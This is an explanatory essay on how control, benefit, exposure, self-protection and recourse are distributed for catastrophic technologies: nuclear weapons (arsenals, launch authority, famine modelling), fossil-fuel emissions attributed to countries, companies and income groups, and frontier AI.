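# Who Creates Catastrophic Technologies and Who Bears Their Risk

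## What is unequal when a few create a risk that many bear?

Catastrophic technologies are those whose use, failure or side effects could seriously harm people across the world. They include nuclear weapons and the burning of fossil fuels, which changes the climate. Many researchers now also count advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A few states hold the nuclear arsenals, a few states and companies account for most greenhouse gas emissions, and a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. The people who could be harmed live everywhere, and most of them have never taken part in decisions about these technologies.

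Critics object that those who create the danger also choose how large it will be and take much of the gain, while people who did neither may be killed. Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophes, makes the related claim that a few powerful groups produce these risks. Defenders of the three technologies reply that the gains have spread far beyond the creators. They credit nuclear deterrence with preventing wars and cheap energy with lifting living standards, and they expect AI to speed up medicine and science. Both sides can be partly right, because "unequal" can refer to several things here, and one can be unequal when another is not.

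### Risk and risk imposition

In ordinary speech, a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. Engineers and economists often use the word for the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity, such as the expected number of deaths. This number is useful for many purposes, but it is a poor guide to inequality because it adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives a choice between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 in the first case and 100 × 0.01 = 1 in the second, so a rule that minimises expected deaths would place nearly all the risk on one person. Anyone who objects to that result is objecting to how the risk is distributed, which the expected number of deaths does not measure.

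One remedy in the encyclopedia is to look at how people take and impose risks. A risk imposition is an act or policy that creates or raises the chance of harm to someone else. Driving through a town is an example, though most people would consider it trivial. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) starts with a case that residents took more seriously. In Chandler, Arizona, in 2018, some of them slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, threw rocks at the cars and even waved guns, partly because they feared that the trials made the streets unsafe.

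Even if the cars never hit anyone, the residents lived with a pure risk, which *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari, 2021) defines as a risk that someone imposes but that never turns into harm. Most catastrophic risk so far is of this kind. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) applies to AI the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between a risk, which people take by their own decision, and a danger, which they face because of someone else's. A sailor who sails through pirate waters takes a risk, while an applicant whom a bank rejects on an AI system's advice faces a danger.

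A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would do serious harm to people across the world. An existential risk is one that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Human extinction fits both definitions. Most global catastrophes would leave survivors, and so would some existential catastrophes, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

### Three roles and seven questions

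The philosophers Hermansson and Hansson distinguish three roles: the decision-maker, who decides whether and how the risk arises; the beneficiary, who gains from it; and the risk-exposed, who may suffer the harm. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) describes these roles as "distinct but compatible", meaning that one party may hold several at once. He insists that the analysis should supplement the usual study of probabilities and severities, not replace it.

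Suppose a company wants to double the chlorine it stores at a chemical plant beside a town. Its directors and shareholders live far away, three hundred workers live in the town, and the prevailing wind blows from the tanks towards a poor district where few people work at the plant. Hermansson and Hansson ask seven questions about cases like this, and Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026) explain each one for nuclear power stations in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*. The questions follow in slightly simpler words, with answers for the chemical plant.

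1. How far do the risk-exposed benefit from the risk? The workers draw wages. A pensioner downwind gets a share of whatever the plant's taxes pay for. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand warn against forcing all such benefits into money.
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? They read this partly as a guard against piling new risks onto people who already carry some, so it matters whether the district also has the motorway and the waste incinerator. Fairness needs a standard, and the model leaves the choice open. Hansson's own is, in brief, that the risk should belong to an equitable system of exchange that works to the exposed person's advantage.
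3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? The company could pay residents or build them a clinic. Some critics regard payment for accepting a risk as a kind of bribe, which is one reason to consider benefits in kind.
4. How far do those who run the risk decide on it? If the town voted for the council that approved the tanks, residents had some part in the decision, though the people downwind may have lost that vote.
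5. Do they have all the relevant information? Information is relevant if it would change what somebody does. The quantity of chlorine and the evacuation route clearly qualify.
6. Are there risk-exposed people whom nobody can inform or include? Small children are one group. People who are not yet born are another, and no consultation will ever reach them.
7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? The directors' bonuses rise with output, and residents have reason to trust their safety assurances a little less for it.

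The tool is useful mainly because the answers differ from person to person. A director decides and benefits without being exposed. A distant shareholder with no real vote only benefits. A worker benefits and is exposed but does not decide, while a pensioner living downwind may be exposed with almost no say or benefit. A plant manager who lives next to the plant decides, benefits and is exposed.

*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) applies Hansson's method to financial software and treats two of these combinations as the most troubling. One is deciding and benefiting without matching exposure to the risk, and the other is being exposed without deciding or benefiting. Someone who gets a small benefit and a small chance of a very large loss is formally a beneficiary, but the paper places them closer to a person who is only exposed. The same reasoning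 applies to any claim that "everyone benefits" from a dangerous technology, because the size of the benefit has to be compared with the size of the possible loss.

*Dr David Douglas in Delft*, an article from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, holds that decision-makers have a duty to the people their decisions could harm when they don't face that harm themselves. In its example, a developer who builds a system for judging job applicants in another industry will never be one of those applicants, and so owes them a system free of racial or sexual bias.

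The roles are harder to bring together across borders. A factory in one country can build a small modular nuclear reactor and ship it to another. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand discuss Indonesia, which has never run a commercial nuclear power station and has considered an untried molten-salt design from a Singapore-based company. The talks took place mainly between policymakers and manufacturers. A resident near the site can perhaps vote against the policymakers, but that vote has no direct effect on the foreign manufacturer.

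### Five things that can be unequal

Three of the inequalities follow directly from the three roles: control over the decision, share of the benefit, and exposure to the harm. It is harder to infer from the roles how well people can protect themselves before the harm arrives or seek recourse afterwards, so self-protection and recourse need separate entries.

Control concerns who could have said no to the risk, and it can be unequal even when nothing bad ever happens. Douglas et al. (2025), who apply the three roles to AI, therefore use the idea of domination. A person is dominated when someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The townspeople are dominated in this sense if the directors can double the chlorine next year without asking anyone.

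People most often try to fix the inequality in benefits, because money is easy to transfer. But a larger payment doesn't change who has control or where the chlorine is.

Exposure combines the chance that harm reaches a person with how badly it hurts them if it does, and people tend to treat the two as one. A pensioner downwind of a chlorine leak may be as likely to breathe the gas as a healthy 30-year-old neighbour but much less likely to survive it.

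People's ability to protect themselves from a risk depends on warning, money and having somewhere to go. Ishmaev and colleagues examined 129 "rollups", services that process transactions outside the main Ethereum blockchain so that users pay lower fees. In 111 of them, or 86 per cent, the operators could change the underlying contracts immediately, leaving users no time to withdraw their money first. They argue that large institutions can often get out early anyway because they have better access and expertise, while ordinary users can't. The incidents they collected from 2022 to 2025 show no matching wave of losses from sudden changes, but they still treat the missing exit as serious because a bad change would trap anyone using the service. These users at least chose to sign up, whereas most people had no such choice about nuclear weapons or climate change and can't leave the planet to avoid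 them.

Recourse is what people who are harmed can obtain afterwards, such as medical care, damages, an apology or a prosecution. It tends to fail as the harm grows, because it requires a court or some other body with power over the responsible party, and a responsible party that still exists and can pay. A leak that kills ten people leaves both in place, but a larger one may bankrupt the company, and a large enough catastrophe could also destroy the courts.

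Philosophers' answers to unfair exposure match this division fairly well. *What is a fair distribution of risk?* proposes to justify the risky activity first, and then to deal with the higher risk to particular people through a combination of consent, precaution and compensation. Consent addresses control, precaution addresses exposure and self-protection, and compensation addresses benefit and recourse. None of the three can replace the others; for example, a town that agreed to the tanks still needs an evacuation plan.

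### If everyone would die

Human extinction would kill the generals, oil executives and AI developers who created the risk, along with their families. Critics of catastrophic technologies often speak as if the creators were gambling only with other people's lives, which is wrong in this case. A shelter might keep the creators alive for some weeks or years, but if anyone survived in it for good, the event was not extinction. Everyone is exposed to the risk of extinction and no one would have recourse afterwards, but people still differ in how much they control the technologies and benefit from them.

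Even when everyone faces the same danger, the benefits and the power to decide can be unequal. Suppose the chemical plant's director has moved in next door, and a new process has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the area. If each person values their own survival at 1,000 units, the risk gives each of them an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units. The director stands to gain 50 units from the process and a resident 2. A director who thinks only of himself goes ahead, though a resident would have refused if asked.

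Even so, sharing the risk restrains the director somewhat. If the chance of disaster rises to 10 per cent, his expected loss rises to 100 units and he refuses too. A director in a distant city, out of danger, would not have this reason to refuse. Defenders of the present arrangement can fairly say that people who would die in the catastrophe have a strong reason to prevent it. But that reason stops creators only when the danger to them outweighs what they stand to gain, and only if they estimate the danger correctly. An over-confident director who puts the chance at one in a million will go ahead even if the true chance is 10 per cent.

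In a lesser catastrophe that most people survive, place, income, health and political power affect who lives, and the creators of the danger may have more of those advantages than the people they endanger. All five inequalities can then apply together. The permanent tyranny also belongs in this group, even though it counts as an existential risk, because the tyrants would benefit from it. Existential risks are therefore not always shared equally, and anyone making an argument about fairness has to specify which outcome they mean.

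### The three technologies under the three roles

The table applies the model to nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time). The beneficiaries column includes benefits that defenders claim and critics dispute.

| Technology | Decision-makers | Beneficiaries | Risk-exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Leaders of nuclear-armed states | Those states, and allies they promise to defend with nuclear weapons, if deterrence works | People in the warring countries, and people elsewhere whom the wider effects would reach |
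| Fossil fuels | Governments, energy companies and, to a smaller degree, large consumers | Producers, and everyone who uses the energy, in very different amounts | People everywhere, above all where the climate does most damage and money to adapt is short |
| Frontier AI | The companies that train the models, their main investors, and governments able to regulate them | Those companies and investors, and users | Users, people whom AI decisions affect, and everyone if the gravest warnings are right |

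Each cell covers many people in different positions. A citizen of a nuclear-armed state, for example, appears in all three columns, with very little in the first. She may live near a likely target, enjoy whatever protection deterrence gives, and cast one vote among millions for the leader who controls the weapons.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to a range of AI risks on a scale from one to five. They judged users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, and the suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data the least. These ratings are opinions, and many of the harms they cover fall well short of catastrophe. The exceptions, from which the experts did not consider suppliers safe, were environmental harm, security weaknesses in AI systems, weapons and cyberattacks,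 and dangerous capabilities in the models themselves. Several of these are routes by which people fear AI could cause a catastrophe, and suppliers seem less protected from them.

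## Who controls nuclear weapons, and who would suffer from their use?

Of the three technologies, nuclear weapons have the fewest decision-makers. Nine states have these weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Both work with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose yearly count is a standard reference. About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles, where armed forces could use them at once or after some preparation. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

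| State | Deployed with missiles or at bases | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

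All of these figures are estimates, and the deployed figures for China and India are especially uncertain. Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 that are on missiles at high alert. The world total is still falling, but only because these two countries are scrapping old weapons. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025.

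### Who can give the order

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Officers verify that the order comes from the president, but neither Congress nor the defence secretary has a veto. The French president and the British prime minister have much the same power. So does Russia's president, although the defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have terminals in the command system, and outsiders don't know whether one of them must agree. In China, the decision belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. India and Pakistan each have a command authority under the prime minister, and the army has great influence in Pakistan's. A North Korean law of 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command and provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and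 has published no rule on who can order their use.

Between nine people and a few dozen, depending on how one counts the committees, hold this power over more than eight billion. They may have to use it very quickly, because a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. The US Department of Defense believes that China's new satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Kristensen and Korda compare the Chinese system to the Russian and American ones, in which two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack before anyone authorises retaliation. This double check guards against false alarms, but such a system is meant to let a leader fire before enemy warheads land, and no parliament can meet in that time.

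Artificial intelligence is already used in these command systems. As far as outsiders can tell, it helps mainly with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and humans still decide whether to launch. But Korda warns in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that some nuclear-armed states are becoming more authoritarian, and that their leaders may not receive accurate information in a crisis or act rationally on it.

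Some countries have nuclear weapons on their soil without controlling them. An estimated 100 to 120 American bombs are at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. Aircraft from several of these countries would carry the bombs in a war, but the US Air Force keeps custody of them. The German government could refuse to fly a nuclear mission but could not order one. The bases are likely targets, so people living near them are at greater risk of attack than most Europeans. Belarus may be in a similar position. Its president claims that the country hosts dozens of Russian warheads, but as of January 2026 Kristensen and Korda had seen no conclusive public evidence of them.

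Until February 2026, the New START treaty limited how many long-range nuclear weapons the two largest nuclear powers could keep ready. Signed in 2010, it capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It counted each bomber as one warhead and excluded short-range bombs, so its totals were lower than SIPRI's. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to the limits for one more year, without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Donald Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea but apparently never answered the Kremlin before the deadline. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that the US government wants a modernised replacement, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that both sides agreed to keep talking. In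 June 2026 SIPRI still found no successor treaty.

When the treaty's limits ended, the public also lost information, because the treaty had required both sides to exchange data about their forces. Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021. France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same, as President Macron ordered more warheads. One of Hermansson and Hansson's seven questions was whether the people exposed to a risk have the relevant information about it, and for nuclear weapons they have less each year.

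### How a war between two states reaches everyone else

Hunger would be the main danger to people far from the fighting, since radioactive contamination is worst near the targets. Scientists warned of a possible "nuclear winter" in the 1980s and have studied how nuclear explosions could cause hunger ever since.

A warhead that explodes over a city gives off heat that can ignite materials kilometres away, and its blast wave smashes buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough to burn and the weather is favourable, the fires merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air can carry soot to great heights. How long the soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove most of it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins some 10 to 15 kilometres up, soot can stay for years because there is almost no rain to wash it out and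 the air grows warmer with height, which keeps the air from mixing vertically. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which makes them rise further, and winds spread them around the globe. Smoke from the Canadian fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019–20 rose in this way and lasted for months, though in far smaller amounts.

Soot overhead blocks some of the sunlight. The land cools quickly, the oceans more slowly, and rainfall patterns change. Crops ripen late or fail in the cold, especially in the northern middle and high latitudes, where Russia and the United States grow much of the grain that other countries buy. Governments that fear shortages at home then stop exporting food, so a country that depends on imported wheat can go hungry even if its own harvest is fair.

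In 2022 an international team of climate, crop and fisheries scientists estimated how many people would go without food after a nuclear war. They fed six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, into a climate model and used the results in models of ocean fishing and of maize, rice, soybean and spring wheat crops. They assumed that stored food runs out in the first year and that all international food trade stops, then calculated how many people each country could still feed at the end of the second year. In the smallest case, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, killing 27 million people directly and leaving 255 million without food. If they explode 500 larger weapons, 164 million people die directly and 2.5 billion are left without food. A war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with 4,400 weapons, kills 360 million directly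 and leaves 5.3 billion without food, out of the 6.7 billion people in the study. In both of the larger wars, hunger threatens about fifteen times as many people as the explosions kill, including people in countries that took no part in the fighting. After the 500-weapon war between India and Pakistan, soot alone cuts the available calories by about a fifth in those two countries, but by more than 80 per cent in China, Russia and the United States if farmers keep feeding livestock as before. Australia and New Zealand do best, while import-dependent countries in Africa and the Middle East suffer badly from the end of trade.

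These numbers are less exact than they look, because the team left out cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses and unusual foods such as seaweed, any of which might save lives. The team also found that even after the 500-weapon war, there would be enough food for everyone to survive if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared equally across the world. That degree of sharing is unlikely, but the finding means that in all but the largest war, many deaths would depend on who could buy food and which countries closed their borders, as well as on how much soot rose into the atmosphere.

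The US Congress asked for an independent review of the science, and the result was the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and left radioactive fallout aside. It went through the same chain from detonation to society and set out what researchers don't know at each step:

- Nobody has good data on how much burnable material modern cities contain, and past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and safety standards have changed.
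- Models can't yet predict reliably how high the smoke from a burning city would rise, or how much soot rain would remove on the way.
- Nobody can forecast with confidence how leaders would conduct the war, or how markets, trade networks and frightened people would respond to it.

Each step relies on the results of the one before, so uncertainty accumulates, and the estimate of deaths at the end is the least certain. The National Academies concluded that researchers cannot currently predict the consequences of any particular war precisely.

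The committee also thought that many older studies had assumed wars too large for today's arsenals. It proposed four scenarios for future work, in which 2,000, 400, 150 or just one warhead would be used. The 4,400-weapon war is more than twice the size of the largest of these, but it would use only a little over half of the warheads in the Russian and US stockpiles. The committee considered the use of around half an arsenal more likely than the use of all of it.

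Uncertainty about soot means the true toll could be lower or higher than the 2022 estimate, and a country deciding how much to worry has to consider both possibilities. This uncertainty does not make famine unlikely. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. Salisbury CND, a local British campaign group, says in *Discussion of the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) that a panel with a United Nations mandate is preparing another report.

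### A small yearly chance over fifty years

Exposure also depends on how likely a nuclear war is. Suppose the chance in any one year is *p* and stays the same, whatever happened in the years before. The chance of getting through one year without a war is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one nuclear war in that period is therefore

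1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At an assumed 1 per cent a year, the risk over 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. At 0.5 per cent a year it is about 22 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent about 5 per cent. Halving even a small yearly risk therefore matters a great deal to people who have to live with it for decades.

If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, a president who serves four years faces about a 4 per cent chance of war during that term, while a child born on inauguration day who lives to 70 faces about a 50 per cent chance of war in their lifetime. Several later leaders will also shape the child's risk, and no single leader is accountable for all of it.

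There is no agreed figure for *p*. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record fits quite different values. If the chance had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 years without nuclear use. The record fits 0.1 per cent even better. It does count against a figure as high as 5 per cent, at which the chance of 80 such years would have been less than one in fifty. The real chance has surely varied too, and was higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in a calm year. *New START* (Sobhan, 2026) reported a United Nations warning in February 2026 that the risk of nuclear use was the highest in decades, but this is a comparison between periods and doesn't give a value for *p*.

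### The case for deterrence

Defenders of nuclear weapons object that such a calculation counts the wars these weapons might cause and ignores the ones they prevent. A government that expects catastrophic retaliation has a very strong reason not to attack. The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945 and have fought nothing comparable since. If nuclear weapons are a main cause of that change, the benefit is huge and extends well beyond the states that own them.

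Bystanders also suffered in earlier wars. In 1939 the British viceroy declared war on India's behalf without consulting its elected politicians. Four years later, a famine that the war helped cause killed perhaps three million people in Bengal. The victims had as little say over the war as people in Kenya or Peru have over nuclear weapons today. If deterrence has prevented a third world war, it has also protected people in such countries, who have paid nothing for it.

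Many governments also want more of this protection, known as extended deterrence, in which a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally with its nuclear weapons. Polish officials have said they would like to host American nuclear bombs. Friedrich Merz, shortly before he became German chancellor in 2025, asked to discuss nuclear sharing with France and Britain. Finland and Sweden were once non-aligned supporters of nuclear disarmament, but a SIPRI researcher told the German broadcaster DW that their policy had changed drastically since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both have signalled that they might accept American nuclear weapons in wartime. Outside Europe, Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025. Pakistan's defence minister suggested that the pact covered nuclear capabilities, although he reportedly also said the opposite. Governments that ask for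 nuclear protection have judged that the added safety is worth the danger, so it would be odd to describe them simply as victims of a risk others imposed.

It is hard to tell how much nuclear deterrence has helped keep the peace since 1945, because trade, the memory of two world wars and American alliances may also have helped. Recent conflicts offer mixed evidence. Nuclear weapons did not prevent a clash between nuclear-armed India and Pakistan in May 2025, when India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. But both governments then took steps to avoid escalation, as deterrence theory would predict. The same year, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to damage some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike.

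### The states that refuse the protection

Austria belongs to no nuclear alliance and has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but it borders Germany and Italy, which both host American bombs. If a war over those bases filled the stratosphere with soot, Austrian harvests would fail along with German ones. In Luhmann's terms, Germany takes a risk by hosting the bombs, while Austria faces a danger from other states' decisions. Austria has already declined nuclear protection, so it can't reduce that danger by leaving an alliance.

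Defenders of deterrence can answer that if it keeps the peace in Europe, Austrians benefit too, whether or not they approve of it and without paying for it. They can add that disarmament by a single power might make war more likely, which would leave Austria worse off for getting what it asked for. Both answers are serious, and both depend on disputed facts: whether deterrence has prevented wars, how often it will fail, and how many people would starve as a result.

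Suppose that a nuclear war would kill thirty times as many people as a conventional war between the same powers. If every great-power war in a nuclear-armed world turned nuclear, deterrence would save lives on average only if it made such wars more than thirty times rarer. The ratio also differs from country to country. A conventional war in Europe might kill very few people in a distant state that relies on imported grain, while a nuclear one could starve a large part of its population. For that state the ratio could run into the hundreds, and deterrence would have to be far more reliable to save lives there on average. Better fire experiments and crop models could narrow estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill, and historians may learn more about why past crises ended peacefully. Even if such research showed that deterrence benefits Austria on balance, Austrians could still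 raise the moral objection that they had no say.

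## Who caused climate change, and who is exposed to it?

Climate change comes from billions of separate acts, such as running a power station, clearing a forest or driving to work, whereas a nuclear war would begin with an order from one of a few leaders. Climate change is already causing harm. The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named floods, heatwaves and wildfires among the consequences and said that "those least responsible are suffering first and worst".

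Whether he is right depends partly on how one counts responsibility. Burning coal, oil or gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat. Land and oceans absorb about half of what people emit, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries, so coal that a Manchester mill burned in 1880 still adds a little to today's warming.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement for 2026, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025, partly because the Iran conflict has cut oil use. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) puts the change between a 1.5 per cent fall and a 0.6 per cent rise. Emissions from deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use would bring the total to about 43.3 billion tonnes, a record.

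### Counting by country

The United States, China and India are the three largest emitters today, but their order depends on the measure. The current shares of fossil carbon dioxide below come from CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), and the figures for all greenhouse gases come from a European Union database reported in Gratton's *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). The historical shares are rounded estimates from Zero Carbon Analytics' *Historical emissions* (2025). The per-person figures are UN estimates reported in Business Standard's *India likely to meet climate targets* (2026).

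| Measure | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fossil carbon dioxide, 2026 | 13% | 32% | 8% |
| Share of all greenhouse gases, 2025 | 11.1% | 29.5% | 8.3% |
| Share of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since the industrial revolution | about 25% | about 11% | about 3.5% |
| Greenhouse gases per person, 2025 | 17.6 tonnes | 11.4 tonnes | 3.1 tonnes |

China now emits about two and a half times as much fossil carbon dioxide as the United States, but the United States has emitted more than twice as much as China over the whole period. Including forest clearing changes the historical totals slightly. Carbon Brief's *World’s biggest historic polluter* includes it and still ranks the United States first, at 542 billion tonnes, with China responsible for 13 per cent of the world's historical emissions and the European Union for 12 per cent.

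People in older industrial countries often object that China and India are now the main problem, which has considerable force for China but less for India. China has overtaken the whole European Union in cumulative emissions, and no plan to stop warming can work without it. Mongabay-India (2025) reported that India's emissions rose by more tonnes in 2024 than any other country's, and the Global Carbon Project expects its fossil emissions to grow by another 4.4 per cent in 2026. But the average Indian still emits about half the world average of 6.4 tonnes, and in 2025 the largest national increase was in the United States. National totals also depend on where borders run. If India split into ten countries, each would look like a minor emitter, even though their combined emissions would be the same.

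In September 2026, economists who compared several ways of counting estimated that developed countries had produced about half of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850. The share falls below 40 per cent if one includes only the 23 countries with a formal duty to provide climate finance. It is higher if one counts only carbon dioxide and much lower if one starts in 1990.

### From an emitter to a loss

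A share of emissions is not yet a share of harm, because warming hurts some places far more than others. Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, put this question to fossil-fuel companies. The same two researchers had put it to countries in 2022, in four steps:

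1. Run a simple climate model with all the world's emissions, which gives a global temperature for each year.
2. Subtract one country's emissions and run the model again. The gap between the two temperatures is that country's contribution to global warming.
3. Convert the global gap into local ones. Larger climate models show that tropical countries warm by only 0.6 to 0.7°C for each degree of global warming, while places near the poles warm by more than 1.5°C.
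4. Turn local temperatures into income, using records from 1960 to 2014 of how economies grew in warmer and cooler years. The damage is the income a country would have had without the emitter's contribution, minus the income it actually had.

Tropical countries lose the most, although they warm the least, because they are already hot. In the records, extra heat slows growth in hot countries and speeds it up in cold ones.

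The researchers applied this to 174 countries for the years 1990 to 2014. They found that the five most damaging emitters, the United States, China, Russia, Brazil and India, had together caused about $6 trillion in lost income, equal to about 11 per cent of one year's world output, or around 0.4 per cent a year over the 25 years. The United States caused 16.5 per cent of all losses and China 15.8 per cent, a much smaller gap than their historical emissions would suggest. American emissions alone cost many countries in South America, Africa and southern Asia 1 to 2 per cent of income per person. The poorest fifth of countries caused almost no losses elsewhere and suffered the most, which supports Guterres's claim.

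By the same calculation, American emissions produced gains of more than 3 to 4 per cent in Canada, Russia and Scandinavia. The researchers did not subtract these gains from the losses, because a better harvest in Canada does not help a farmer in India.

Each step adds uncertainty, so the researchers repeated the calculation with different climate models and settings, producing two million possible values for each pair of countries in each year. They counted only losses that were clearly distinguishable from statistical noise. This cut-off can give countries with similar emissions very different results. Pakistan emitted an average of 35 million tonnes of carbon a year and Bolivia 32 million, yet the researchers could attribute $130 billion in losses to Pakistan and none to Bolivia. Bolivia's emissions surely did some harm, but too little for the method to detect.

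Economists also disagree about how long the harm lasts. Small losses compound into large ones if a hot year permanently lowers a country's growth path, but not if the economy soon catches up. In their later study of companies, Callahan and Mankin assume that the economy recovers from extreme heat within two or three years. That study also finds mild losses in cold countries, where the earlier one found gains, because it measures extreme heat and allows the cost of each hot spell to rise with average temperatures. Both studies find the heaviest losses in the tropics, so that finding deserves more trust than any claim that northern countries have profited from warming.

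### Companies and their customers

The company study covers 111 large producers of coal, oil and gas. It measures heat by the temperature of the five hottest days in each year. ExxonMobil's emissions raised that temperature by an average of 0.036°C between 1991 and 2020. A tropical region loses a little more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree on those days. An extra 0.036°C reduces a year's growth by roughly 0.036 points, or about $36 million in an economy of $100 billion. Such losses add up to trillions of dollars over many regions and thirty years.

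| Company | Losses from extreme heat, 1991–2020 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $2.05 trillion | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | $2.00 trillion | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | $1.98 trillion | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | $1.91 trillion | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | $1.45 trillion | 0.59–2.60 |
| All 111 companies | $28 trillion | 12–49 |

State-owned companies such as Saudi Aramco and Gazprom account for half of the study's $28 trillion in losses, so a campaign against shareholder-owned oil companies would miss that half. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but even the 99 per cent range for each of the top five companies is entirely above zero.

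The total covers only damage from heat, not from floods, storms or rising seas. It is also in dollars, which makes losses in poor countries look small. The top five companies made the heat of 1998 in India 0.08°C worse and the heat of 2012 in the United States 0.09°C worse. Chevron's share of the damage is $1.9 billion in India and $28.8 billion in the United States, although India had about three times as many people. Much of the gap is due to Americans having far more money to lose.

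The study attributes to oil companies the emissions from producing this fuel and from customers burning it. The companies can reply that they burned only a small part of it themselves. The emissions from a litre of petrol that ExxonMobil sells to a driver in Texas count towards the company's total, the American total and the driver's own. Each way of counting is legitimate, but adding the totals together would count the same emissions more than once. A company's total also includes emissions that depended partly on other people's decisions.

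If Chevron had left its oil in the ground, other producers would have sold more. Callahan and Mankin hold the rest of the oil trade fixed when they remove Chevron, so their estimate assumes that nobody replaces the company's oil. The $1.98 trillion is therefore better read as Chevron's share of the responsibility than as the amount the world would have saved without the company. The fact that others would have sold more oil doesn't excuse Chevron, but it does weaken the claim a court may want, that the damage would not have happened "but for" the company.

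The emissions from assembling a phone in China for a European buyer count towards China's total. When the 2022 study assigned emissions to the consuming country instead, the damages attributed to China fell by 9 per cent and those attributed to Russia by 15 per cent, while those attributed to some European countries rose by 10 to 20 per cent. China was still among the largest contributors.

### Rich and poor people

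Counting by country also hides differences within countries, such as those between a Chinese factory owner and a Chinese farmhand. In *High-income groups disproportionately contribute to climate extremes worldwide* (2025), Schöngart, Nicholls and colleagues divided emissions from 1990 to 2020 among income groups according to what each group consumed and invested in. They then used emulators, which are fast statistical approximations of large climate models, to estimate how each group's emissions had changed temperatures and extreme weather. They did not put a monetary value on these changes, so their results avoid the dispute about economic growth.

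Schöngart and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the warming to the richest 10 per cent of people and one-fifth to the richest 1 per cent. People in the richest 10 per cent contributed, on average, 6.5 times as much per person as the global average, and those in the richest 1 per cent contributed 20 times as much. Their contributions to extreme heat that used to occur once in a hundred years were 7 and 26 times the average. The researchers also found that emissions from the richest 10 per cent in the United States and in China had led to a two- to threefold increase in heat extremes across vulnerable regions.

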